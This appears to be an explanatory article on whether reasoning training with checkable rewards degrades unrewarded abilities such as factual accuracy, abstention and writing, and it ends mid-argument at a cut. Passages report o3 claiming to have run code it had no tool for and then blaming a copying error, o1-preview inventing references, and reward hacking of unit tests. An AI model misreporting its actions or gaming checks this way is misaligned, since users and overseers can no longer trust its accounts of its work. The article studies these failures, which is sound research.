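# Does reasoning training inherently harm the skills it cannot check, or is the harm temporary?

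## What does it mean to say that reasoning training harms skills it cannot check?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI brought the term into use in September 2024 with its o1 models, and Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon had similar models. Developers make these models by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and computer code. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A year later, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison 2025).

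Some early reasoning models were better than their predecessors at mathematics and worse at other things. The best-known case is OpenAI's o3, which stated falsehoods on 33% of a set of questions about public figures, more than twice the rate of o1. Such results led to a dispute about whether training on checkable problems damages abilities that cannot be checked, and whether any such damage is inherent to the method or resulted from how developers first used it. People on both sides use "harm" and "cannot check" loosely, and much of their disagreement depends on what they mean by those words.

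### How developers make a reasoning model

Few companies publish their full training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, documenting the training stages and data for the Allen Institute's open family of models of the same name. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model reads up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Most of what the finished model can recall about the world comes from this stage. After pretraining, the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions.

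Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers show the model example requests paired with good replies and train it to imitate the replies. For a reasoning model, many of these examples contain long worked solutions. Olmo 3 then went through preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of replies, one better than the other. Its developers started reinforcement learning only after that. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, pretraining and its extensions took about 47 days, and everything afterwards took about nine.

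In reinforcement learning, unlike the earlier stages, the model has no examples to imitate. It generates its own responses, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Before RLVR, the score usually came from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes reward models from the verifiers used in RLVR. A reward model assigns a number to the whole response without access to a reference answer. A verifier extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the reference answer, and returns 1 if they are equivalent and 0 if not.

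Verifiers are attractive because they let a model train on more attempts. Helen Toner points out in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that if people must grade every attempt, the model gets only as many attempts as the developer can pay graders for. With automatic grading, the limit is mainly computing power.

### One problem, one training step

A good illustration is a problem from a 2025 American mathematics competition, used in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026). How many ordered pairs of integers (x, y), both from −100 to 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0? The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so a pair works when either factor is zero. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

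Suppose this problem turns up in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that went straight from pretraining to RLVR. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, gives the settings. Each step uses 32 questions, and the model writes 16 separate answers to each, 512 in all. The answers differ because the model picks each token partly at random. Say that four of the 16 answers to our problem end in 117, and that the other twelve go wrong, some of them by counting (0, 0) twice and arriving at 118. The verifier gives the four a 1 and the twelve a 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, but if all 16 answers comply, that part cancels out.)

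The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO, then grades each answer against its own group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens of the four correct answers more probable and those of the twelve wrong answers less probable. The next step uses the next 32 questions. DeepSeek ran 10,400 such steps, sampling more than five million answers in total.

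If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group; the Olmo 3 developers discard such groups. The model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before this kind of training can make it solve the problem often.

The score also applies to the whole response. A response that makes two mistakes and reaches 117 by luck gets the same score of 1 as a correct derivation, and training reinforces every token in it equally. A false historical aside in the middle of the solution would not change the reward.

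DeepSeek's objective discourages change in general by subtracting a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL) that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference copy. Its effect is limited because DeepSeek computed it on the training questions, which restrains the model's behaviour on other requests only indirectly, and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The Olmo 3 developers dropped the penalty, as they say others commonly do.

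### Checkability is a matter of degree

Tasks differ in how easily and reliably someone can judge an output correct, though discussions of RLVR tend to divide them into verifiable and unverifiable. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks real quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by quality rather than only passed or failed. A task can have some of these properties and lack others.

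A sum with a known answer is among the easiest tasks to check, though even that check can be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the matching of final answers "simple but brittle", because a model can solve the problem and still be marked wrong for writing the answer in an unexpected form. The check is also easy largely because someone has already worked out the answer. Wei notes that without an answer key, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them.

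A unit test is a small program that runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Passing the tests is good evidence that the code works, but not proof. *TritonRL* (2025) warns that tests often miss edge cases, so a model can learn to write code that passes without solving the task. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

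Facts that someone can look up are slightly harder to check than arithmetic. For a short question with one answer, such as the year of a treaty, a reference answer works nearly as well as it does in arithmetic. Open questions take more effort. For Wei's example, "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps but does not include every correct answer. A long essay full of factual claims is harder still, since checking them all can take longer than writing the essay did.

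Unlike its facts, that essay's quality has no reference answer. A developer can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have another language model score the essay against it. Olmo 3's training shows how gradual the shift is from exact checks to judgment. Its developers compared answers for mathematics, ran test cases for code, and used small functions to check instructions that set exact constraints. For general conversation they used an AI judge, which had a reference answer for some requests and none for others. All these scores went into the same reinforcement learning run. But as Toner says, nothing guarantees that an AI judge's verdict will track what the developer cares about.

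The hardest judgements to check are those that only time can test. Wei's example is a new diet, which can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to evaluate. A scientist's choice of research programme is similar. A decade later, the outcome may show whether the choice was right, but by then many other things will have affected the outcome too.

A task can have a definite answer and still not be easy to check. Toner gives the example of asking whether a certain reaction will produce a certain substance, which takes a laboratory to find out. Toner contrasts this with asking for a poem that must meet particular constraints. The poem has no single correct version, but a reader can quickly see whether it meets the constraints.

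Factual accuracy and abstention (refusing to answer or admitting to not knowing), the two abilities at the centre of the dispute, fall in the middle of the scale from checkable to uncheckable, though writers often call both "unverifiable". If a question has a reference answer, a program that can sort replies into right and wrong needs little extra work to identify declined answers too. The developer then has to decide how many points a declined answer earns, and the verifier does not limit that choice. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts support from cited sources and "calibrated refusal" among the things an RLVR reward can include. Without a reference answer, the check is harder, because whether a model should have declined depends on what it could have answered reliably.

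"Skills it cannot check" covers both skills that have no easy and reliable check, such as literary quality or long-range judgement, and skills that have one that a given training run may have left out, such as answering short factual questions. If a model's developers never rewarded factual accuracy, its loss or later recovery is weak evidence about what happens to essay writing.

### Regression, neglect and slower improvement

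A regression means that a model does worse on some test than it did before training, or worse than its predecessor did. Comparing one model before and after RLVR isolates the effect of the training, but a gap between o3 and o1 may also come from differences in size, pretraining data or instruction tuning.

A fall also depends on what one counts. Imagine a model that answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 20. After training it declines none, and gets 55 right and 45 wrong. Its accuracy has risen by five points, while its hallucination rate, taken as the share of all questions that it answers falsely, has risen by 15. Someone who calls this an improvement and someone who calls it a regression can both be reading the numbers correctly. (Published hallucination rates also divide by different things, some by all questions, some by all claims, and some by only the questions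 that the model did not answer correctly. In this invented case the last method gives 60% before training and 100% after.)

Training neglects an ability when nothing in the reward targets it. The ability may then stay the same, drift as a side effect of other changes, or improve through transfer, which is a gain or loss in an ability that nobody trained directly. According to DeepSeek-AI, R1-Zero was neglected in this sense, because its training focused narrowly on reasoning tasks and left it limited in writing and open-domain question answering. This doesn't mean that training made it worse at those tasks, since a model can be limited at them without ever having been better.

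Slower improvement involves no loss. If a model's score rises from 40 to 80 in mathematics and from 50 to 55 in essay writing, its essays have improved less than its mathematics, but they have still improved. Wei predicts a "jagged edge of intelligence" of this kind, with AI much stronger at verifiable tasks. Karpathy likewise observed, in a post that MarketNews reprinted, that tasks that are easy to verify progress rapidly while many others "lag by comparison". Neither says that the lagging abilities decline.

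Press coverage has mixed these claims. The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming but is "falling short" elsewhere, which could mean only that other skills are improving slowly. It then quotes Laura Perez-Beltrachini of the University of Edinburgh saying that systems trained this way will focus on one task "and start forgetting about others". Forgetting means that a skill gets worse, and showing that takes different evidence from showing slow progress.

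### Three positions and what they predict

The strongest claim, the *inherent damage* position, is that RLVR damages unchecked skills whatever else developers do. Perez-Beltrachini's remark is close to this, though one quoted sentence is not enough to show that she thinks developers could do nothing to prevent the damage. The argument for the position is that a network uses the same parameters for many abilities. Thousands of updates that favour correct mathematics will change those parameters, and nothing in the reward protects the other abilities that depend on them.

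On the *coverage* position, training improves the skills the reward covers, and its effect on other skills depends on transfer and on what else developers train. Tu and colleagues are close to this view. They describe a "tax" of side effects, including reduced abstention, but call it "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR" and want developers to reward reliability alongside correctness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise holds that verifiable rewards capture "only a narrow notion of quality" and should complement training on human preferences, not replace it. On this position, how much a skill improves without its own reward is an empirical question. Toner considers how far gains in automatically graded areas will spill over into other tasks to be one of the two big open questions about AI progress.

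On the *early recipes* position, the losses are faults of the first attempts and disappear as developers get better at the method. An OpenAI spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said something similar in the same New York Times article, that hallucinations are "not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models" and that the company was working to reduce the higher rates in o3. The evidence people cite most often for this position is the lower hallucination rates that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 a few months later.

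| Case | Inherent damage | Coverage | Early recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model gets RLVR on mathematics and nothing else | Unchecked skills fall, and fall further with more training | Some fall, some stay flat, some rise | Crude versions cause losses, careful ones do not |
| Developers add a reward for accuracy or abstention | Partial relief at best | The rewarded skill recovers, others need not | Recovery, though a better recipe might have achieved it without the extra reward |
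| Newer models receive much more RLVR | Losses persist or grow | Results differ from skill to skill | Losses fade across the board |
| A skill has no cheap check, such as essay writing | It falls | It follows transfer and whatever other training it gets | It recovers along with the rest |

Falling hallucination rates are weak evidence on whether reasoning training harms the skills it doesn't reward or whether the harm came from flaws in early training methods, because both explanations predict the fall. Developers can check factual accuracy well enough to reward it, so it may have recovered because they rewarded it. Skills without an answer key are a better test of the two explanations.

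"Better recipe" is also ambiguous. After R1-Zero, DeepSeek built R1 with additional stages: a few thousand conversational examples at the start, later supervised training that included writing and other non-reasoning data, and a final round of reinforcement learning that used reward models for general requests. This recipe is certainly better, and it works by widening what the training covers. If every improvement is of this type, the early recipes position is the same as the coverage position. The two differ only if the early recipes position predicts that neglected skills come back without training aimed at them.

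The claim that the damage is inherent also has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version is that all RLVR harms the skills it cannot check, and one clean case in which such a skill holds steady or improves would refute it. The weaker version is that RLVR always pulls these skills down, but other training can offset the effect. A finished model's success would not refute the weaker version, but if that version is right, RLVR without the other training should bring the loss back.

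## Which abilities fell in the first reasoning models, and by how much?

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and a smaller reasoning model, o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). A system card is a developer's report on a model's training and test results. This one includes results from two tests of factual accuracy. PersonQA asks for publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about 4,000 short questions on a wide range of subjects. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are OpenAI's. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that both of OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions.

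| Test and model | Correct | Hallucinated | Unanswered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

OpenAI does not say whether its hallucination rate is a share of all questions or only of those answered. The SimpleQA results suggest all questions, because accuracy and hallucination rate add up to almost exactly 100% for o3 and o4-mini, as they would for models that answer nearly everything. If so, o1 left 37 of every 100 PersonQA questions unanswered and o3 left only 8. Of the questions they answered, o1 got 75% right and o3 got 64%. So o3 abstained less and was also wrong more often when it answered. If the rate instead covers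 only answered questions, o1 left 44 unanswered and o3 left 12, and they got 84% and 67% of their answers right, so both differences remain.

The lower success rate on answered questions doesn't show that o3 knew less than o1. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1 did, and its totals include 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the 63 questions that o1 attempted, it would need to get only 41% of the additional 29 right to produce the published figures. Its success rate may have fallen because it attempted harder questions that o1 skipped. Checking this would take question-by-question results, but Willison (2025), in *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, could find no published details of PersonQA beyond the summary figures.

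OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse than the larger models, since smaller models know less about the world. On the gap between o1 and o3, it said only that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both right and wrong, and that the cause needed more research. It described the effect on SimpleQA as minor.

Whether o3 was worse than o1 overall on PersonQA depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. With no penalty, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47. If each wrong answer cancels a right one, o1 leads by 31 to 26. The two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is about 0.7 of the credit for a right one. On this test, therefore, o3 was clearly worse than o1 at abstaining, but it got more facts right.

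### GPT-4o as the baseline

o1 was already a reasoning model, so comparing it with o3 can't show the initial effect of reasoning training. OpenAI's earlier system cards include GPT-4o, its main model before the o1 series, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The PersonQA results below come from the o1 card (OpenAI, 2024) and the o3-mini card (OpenAI, 2025). The last two columns again assume that the rates are shares of all questions.

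| Model | Correct | Hallucinated | Unanswered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 30% | 20% | 63% |
| o1, as of December 2024 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.4% | 52.4% | 19.2% | 35% |
| o1-mini | 19.6% | 27.4% | 53.0% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 21.7% | 14.8% | 63.5% | 59% |

The first reasoning models look better against this baseline. On PersonQA, GPT-4o hallucinated on 30% of the questions and o1 on 20%, and o1 also got more of them right. o1 improved on SimpleQA as well, with accuracy rising from GPT-4o's 38% to 47% and hallucinations falling from 61% to 44%. o3's 33% hallucination rate on PersonQA is close to GPT-4o's, and its success rate on the questions it answered (64%) is almost the same. o3 therefore lost o1's reduction in hallucinations, and it answered more questions than GPT-4o with about the same reliability.

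The size of the loss also depends on which version of o1 is the baseline. In December 2024 o1 scored 55% for accuracy and 20% for hallucination. By April 2025 OpenAI was reporting 47% and 16% for o1, explaining that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of live models. o3's hallucination rate is double that of the later o1 and about two thirds higher than that of the earlier one.

The small models are harder still to reconcile with a steady decline. o3-mini, which came out in January 2025, left almost two thirds of the PersonQA questions unanswered and had the lowest hallucination rate of any model in these cards. Three months later o4-mini left only 16% unanswered and hallucinated more than three times as often. OpenAI trained both with large-scale reinforcement learning, so that method alone can't explain why one was so cautious and the other so ready to guess. The cards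 say too little about the training to identify what changed. (Caution had a price as well, since o1-mini and o3-mini both got fewer questions right than GPT-4o-mini.)

Abstention had already fallen and recovered in earlier models. OpenAI tests its models for social bias with a set of questions called BBQ. Some are ambiguous, meaning they don't give enough information to settle the answer, so the correct choice is "Unknown". GPT-4o chose correctly on 97% of these, but o1-preview, the first reasoning model that OpenAI released, did so on only 63%. On the unambiguous questions, o1-preview scored 94%, up from GPT-4o's 72%. By December 2024, the full o1 scored 96% on the ambiguous questions and 93% on the others. OpenAI reported the recovery without explaining it. o3 later scored 94% on the ambiguous questions, but o3-mini and o4-mini scored only 82%.

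### Questions that nobody could answer

Every PersonQA question has an answer, so a model should decline only when it doesn't know. A model should also decline questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram when the owner hasn't mentioned the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some of the questions lack essential details or contain false assumptions. Others concern events after the model's training data ends, matters of opinion or things that nobody knows.

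To test how models handle missing information in mathematics and science, the researchers took problems from three well-known tests, choosing ones that give facts and then ask a question, and deleted the facts. An AI judge then decided whether each response abstained, which could mean refusing, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. The judge was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

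Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were made from. The reasoning models were a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1, and s1.1, a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Abstention fell by 24% on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 had become more accurate on questions that do have answers. The models often invented the missing facts and then solved the resulting problem.

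This regression has a well-matched baseline, but it is limited evidence about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek made its reasoning version of Llama by training the model to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from a version of R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the smaller models trained this way had no reinforcement learning stage. The 24% figure therefore includes at least one model that lost some of its ability to abstain through imitation alone.

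More direct evidence comes from the Tulu 3 models, which the Allen Institute released in a version for each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention improved in most scenarios through instruction tuning and preference tuning, then got worse after RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. This happened in both the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models. For questions with missing details, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during instruction tuning. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few questions of that kind, which may explain some of the drop.

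Some of s1.1's failure to abstain also came from how long it reasoned before answering. The researchers cut off the same trained model's chain of thought at different points, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. Results for o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

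The models had not entirely lost the ability to notice a bad question. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the chains of thought expressed uncertainty even when the final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't. Both reasoning models and ordinary ones abstained better when the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) described when not to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying problem, but the improvement suggests that part of the apparent loss of ability is a habit of always finishing with an answer.

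### Invented actions

A model can also make false statements about its own work. In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version it tested had no tool for running code, yet the model often claimed to have run some. In one conversation, it gave a number as prime and said that a program had confirmed this. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, the model attributed the mistake to a copying error. In another conversation, it claimed to have done a calculation on a MacBook Pro.

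Transluce found that o1 and o3-mini also made such claims, and that OpenAI's reasoning models did so more than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. This is a regression relative to those two models, but it could have several causes. Transluce suggested that rewards for correct outcomes might encourage the behaviour. It also pointed out that OpenAI removes the chain of thought from earlier turns of a conversation, so a model asked how it reached its last answer no longer has access to its reasoning and may make up an account of it. Keeping the reasoning available would address that cause without new training. Because Transluce was looking for failures, its examples are weak evidence of how often they happen in ordinary use.

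OpenAI had already looked for something similar in o1-preview. It had GPT-4o check the model's responses to about 100,000 artificial prompts for signs of deception, including cases where the chain of thought indicated that information in the answer was invented. OpenAI found 43 such cases, or 0.04%. Most occurred when the model was asked for references, which it couldn't look up, so it made up plausible ones. The result shows a weakness in o1-preview, but without a comparable figure for a model that had no reasoning training, we can't tell whether that training made the problem worse.

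### DeepSeek's R1 and V3

DeepSeek itself reported where R1 falls short of V3, its general-purpose chat model. Both models started from the same pretrained network, so differences in size or pretraining can't explain the gaps. But DeepSeek made R1 by putting that pretrained network through a different series of training stages, not by adding reasoning training to the finished V3. Where R1 does worse, it may never have learned the skill to V3's level.

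*DeepSeek-R1* lists four areas in which R1 "falls short" of V3, without giving scores: function calling (writing the structured commands that let a model operate other software), conversations over several turns, complex role-playing, and output in JSON, a standard data format. Two of these are easy to check, at least in part, since a short program can test whether JSON is valid or a command has the right form. The list therefore doesn't match the division between checkable and uncheckable skills very well. It fits better with the idea that R1's training concentrated on other tasks.

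R1 answered 30.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, up from 24.9% for V3, which counts against the claim that reasoning training always makes a model worse at recalling facts. These figures cover only correct answers, so they don't show whether R1 also hallucinated less. A model can give more right answers and more wrong ones at the same time, as o3 did.

R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese version of the test, below V3's 68.0%. DeepSeek says that safety training made R1 refuse some of the questions, and that it would have scored above 70% without this training. If so, the fall came from a different kind of reinforcement learning, and R1 had the opposite problem from o3, declining questions it could have answered.

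Software engineering improved less than mathematics. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software projects, compared with 42.0% for V3. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for V3. Programs can check software too, but DeepSeek said the checks took so long that it had not used large-scale reinforcement learning much in this area.

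The experimental R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek reports no readability test of the pretrained network, so the size of any fall is unknown. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language, which turned out to be easy to check. The reward made the chain of thought more readable but slightly lowered performance on reasoning tasks.

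### Writing and following instructions

There is little early evidence on writing, which has no answer key. When OpenAI introduced o1-preview in September 2024, it asked human trainers to compare the model's responses with GPT-4o's on difficult open-ended requests, without telling them which model wrote which. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on "some natural language tasks". *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news report on the release, says they preferred GPT-4o for "personal writing".

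The result for personal writing counts as a regression against the GPT-4o baseline. For the other language tasks, "not preferred" could mean a tie. This kind of test also can't separate the effect of RLVR from everything else OpenAI did differently with the two models, such as how much it trained each one on writing.

R1, by contrast, had a win rate of 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 70.0% for V3. The benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's open-ended responses with those of a reference model. DeepSeek took the result as a sign of strength in writing and attributed the improvement to the general benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning. But R1's later training also included writing examples and rewards based on human preferences, so the gain doesn't show what training on checkable problems alone would have done. The judge was also a model, whereas OpenAI's test used people.

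The comparison between R1 and V3 is again the best controlled for instruction following. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about the format of its response, a skill that a program can check. R1 scored 83.3%, 2.8 points below V3's 86.1%. DeepSeek nonetheless called R1's result impressive and credited the instruction-following data from the final stages of training. That data may have kept the loss small.

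Other models did not share this loss. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, placed o1-preview first on its leaderboard for precise instruction following, ahead of ordinary chat models. OpenAI tested a related skill, knowing whose instructions to follow when the user's conflict with the system's or the developer's. In the December 2024 system card, o1 correctly handled 78% of conflicts between system and user, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained o1 on examples of such conflicts. It then gave GPT-4o the same kind of training, and eight weeks later, in the o3-mini system card, it reported 78% for both o1 and GPT-4o.

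## Why would a reward for right answers neglect everything else?

In early results, abstention fell in some reasoning models and rose in others. A short calculation partly explains this difference by showing when training with a reward that doesn't score a trait will raise that trait, lower it or leave it unchanged.

As Yin and colleagues write the objective, RLVR searches for the policy π (the model, regarded as a probability distribution over responses) that maximises

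E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this formula, x is a training question, y is a response sampled from the model, and E is the average over both. R is the verifier's score, either 1 or 0. The last term is the KL penalty, where π_ref is the reference copy. Yin and colleagues set the penalty's strength, β, to zero in their runs, so their training maximises only the reward.

The reward R depends only on the final answer, so by definition it neglects everything else. Whether the neglected traits get worse depends on how they relate to right answers.

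### How a trait can change without its own reward

Suppose that before training the model gives response y to some question with probability p₀(y). In an idealised picture of reinforcement learning, training multiplies this probability by a factor that grows with the reward:

p_L(y) = p₀(y) · exp(L · R(y)) / Z

L is the strength of optimisation, starting from 0, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. (If the objective includes a KL penalty towards the original model, this formula gives the exact optimum, with L = 1/β.)

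A trait f is anything that assigns a number to a response, such as 1 if it abstains and 0 if it doesn't, or the number of false statements in it. Differentiating the logarithm of p_L(y) with respect to L gives R(y) − R̄, where R̄ is the current average reward. Responses that score above the average gain probability, and the others lose it. The average of f therefore changes at the rate

Σ p_L(y) · f(y) · (R(y) − R̄) = E[f · R] − E[f] · E[R] = Cov(f, R)

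The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to score higher, and negative if they tend to score lower. If false historical asides are as common in right solutions as in wrong ones, the covariance is zero and the reward does not directly make them more or less common. Checking one's arithmetic probably has a positive covariance with right answers, so it would become more common even if the reward didn't score it directly.

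The reward itself pushes a trait down only when their covariance is negative, meaning that responses with more of the trait tend to score lower. Clear explanation could be such a trait if the model had a limited number of tokens and explaining used them up before it reached its answer. Keeping to one language may have been a mild case in DeepSeek's R1, since rewarding it slightly lowered performance on reasoning tasks.

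Rewards of 0 and 1 also limit how far a trait can move. As L grows, the wrong responses disappear and the right ones keep their original proportions, so the trait ends up as common as it was among the model's right responses before training. If 30% of all responses explain their steps clearly but only 24% of the right ones do, the share of clear explanations falls to 24%.

Real training doesn't follow the idealised formula exactly, because a network can't adjust each response separately. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a version that holds for any training step by replacing the reward with the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. The result is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

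Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When the hints were right 10% or 25% of the time, the models ended up ignoring them. When the hints were right 75% or 90% of the time, two out of three training runs produced a model that followed almost every hint, including wrong ones. At 50%, one run in three did. The reward was the same throughout, but only in some runs was the model right more often when it followed the hint. A model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, so hints help it only if they are right more often than that.

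A positive covariance can therefore spread a bad habit as easily as a good one. Chance can also matter a lot, since runs in the experiment with equally reliable hints came out differently. Soubki and colleagues say their equation is meant to explain changes after they happen, not to forecast them, because the covariance itself changes during training.

### Abstention under two scoring rules

Abstention is the clearest example of a trait that training with an ordinary verifier reduces. A model might abstain on half of its attempts at a set of questions and guess on the rest, with 20% of its guesses being right.

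| Response | Share of attempts | Score, no penalty | Score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| Abstention | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | | 0.1 | −0.3 |

Let f be 1 for an abstention and 0 for any other response. Abstentions score 0 with or without a penalty for wrong answers, so E[f · R] is zero and the covariance of f and R is −E[f] · E[R]. Without a penalty, this is −0.5 × 0.1 = −0.05, and abstention dies out. A one-point penalty for wrong answers changes the covariance to −0.5 × (−0.3) = +0.15, so abstention becomes more common.

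Losing abstentions is a problem when the model doesn't know the facts. Practice on other questions can't teach it those facts, but can change how readily it guesses. If the model could learn the right answers, training would remove its wrong answers along with its abstentions. Suppose 20% of its guesses are right both before and after training, and training changes only how often it answers. At L = 10, without the penalty, abstention falls from 50% to 12%, so right answers rise from 10% of attempts to 18% and wrong answers from 40% to 70%. With the penalty, the model abstains more than 99% of the time.

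This resembles the change from o1 to o3 on PersonQA, where right and wrong answers both became more common. We can't be sure the same mechanism caused that change, because OpenAI has not published the rewards it used.

The penalty can be any size. If a wrong answer costs λ points and the model's chance of being right is q, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering pays only if q is greater than λ/(1 + λ). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold t, the developer should therefore set the penalty to

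λ = t / (1 − t)

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a 75% threshold requires 3 points, and a 90% threshold requires 9. Ordinary 0/1 scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, so its threshold is zero and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

### Why a penalty can overshoot

The threshold formula describes the best policy under a given score, but training may not find that policy. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a penalty can instead drive a model towards refusing everything. This can happen when answering every question would lose points on average and the model's tendency to abstain is partly shared across questions, because training on the hard questions then suppresses answers to the easy ones too.

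A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. If p is the probability of answering, the reward's push and the penalty's pull back towards the original model are both proportional to p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so both effects weaken together and the model stays stuck at rarely answering. Within ten training steps in Che and colleagues' tests, the rule made language models stop answering questions they could still solve.

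GRPO adds another problem because it divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of its group's rewards. If 15 of 16 responses abstain and the other is wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −√15, or about −3.9, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, the size of the penalty has no effect, and the confidence threshold for answering moves to 50% regardless of what the developer intended.

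Some published methods use a penalty of 1 from the start. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the scores of +1, 0 and −1 in TruthRL, a 2025 training method, amount to a fixed threshold of 50%. *KARL* (2026) used the same scores to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions. Early in training, the model abstained so often that all responses within a group earned the same reward, and learning stopped. This happened because abstaining always beats the group average when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. Under 0/1 scoring, such groups have no effect.

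Che and colleagues propose a different design, in which the model always answers and also reports its confidence. Training rewards correct answers and confidence that matches the model's actual chance of being right. The developer applies the threshold only when people use the model, by withholding answers whose reported confidence falls below it. The collapse is therefore evidence against one way of rewarding abstention, and reinforcement learning may still be able to teach it in another way.

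### The argument that tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models guess. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. The paper makes one argument about where false statements come from and another about why later training fails to remove them.

The first part concerns pretraining. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training data with an equal number of random false ones, and asks which are valid. Any language model can take this test, by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

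error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model generates false statements, and the misclassification rate is how often it fails the validity test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and false statements. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. δ is how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and pretraining tends to make it small.

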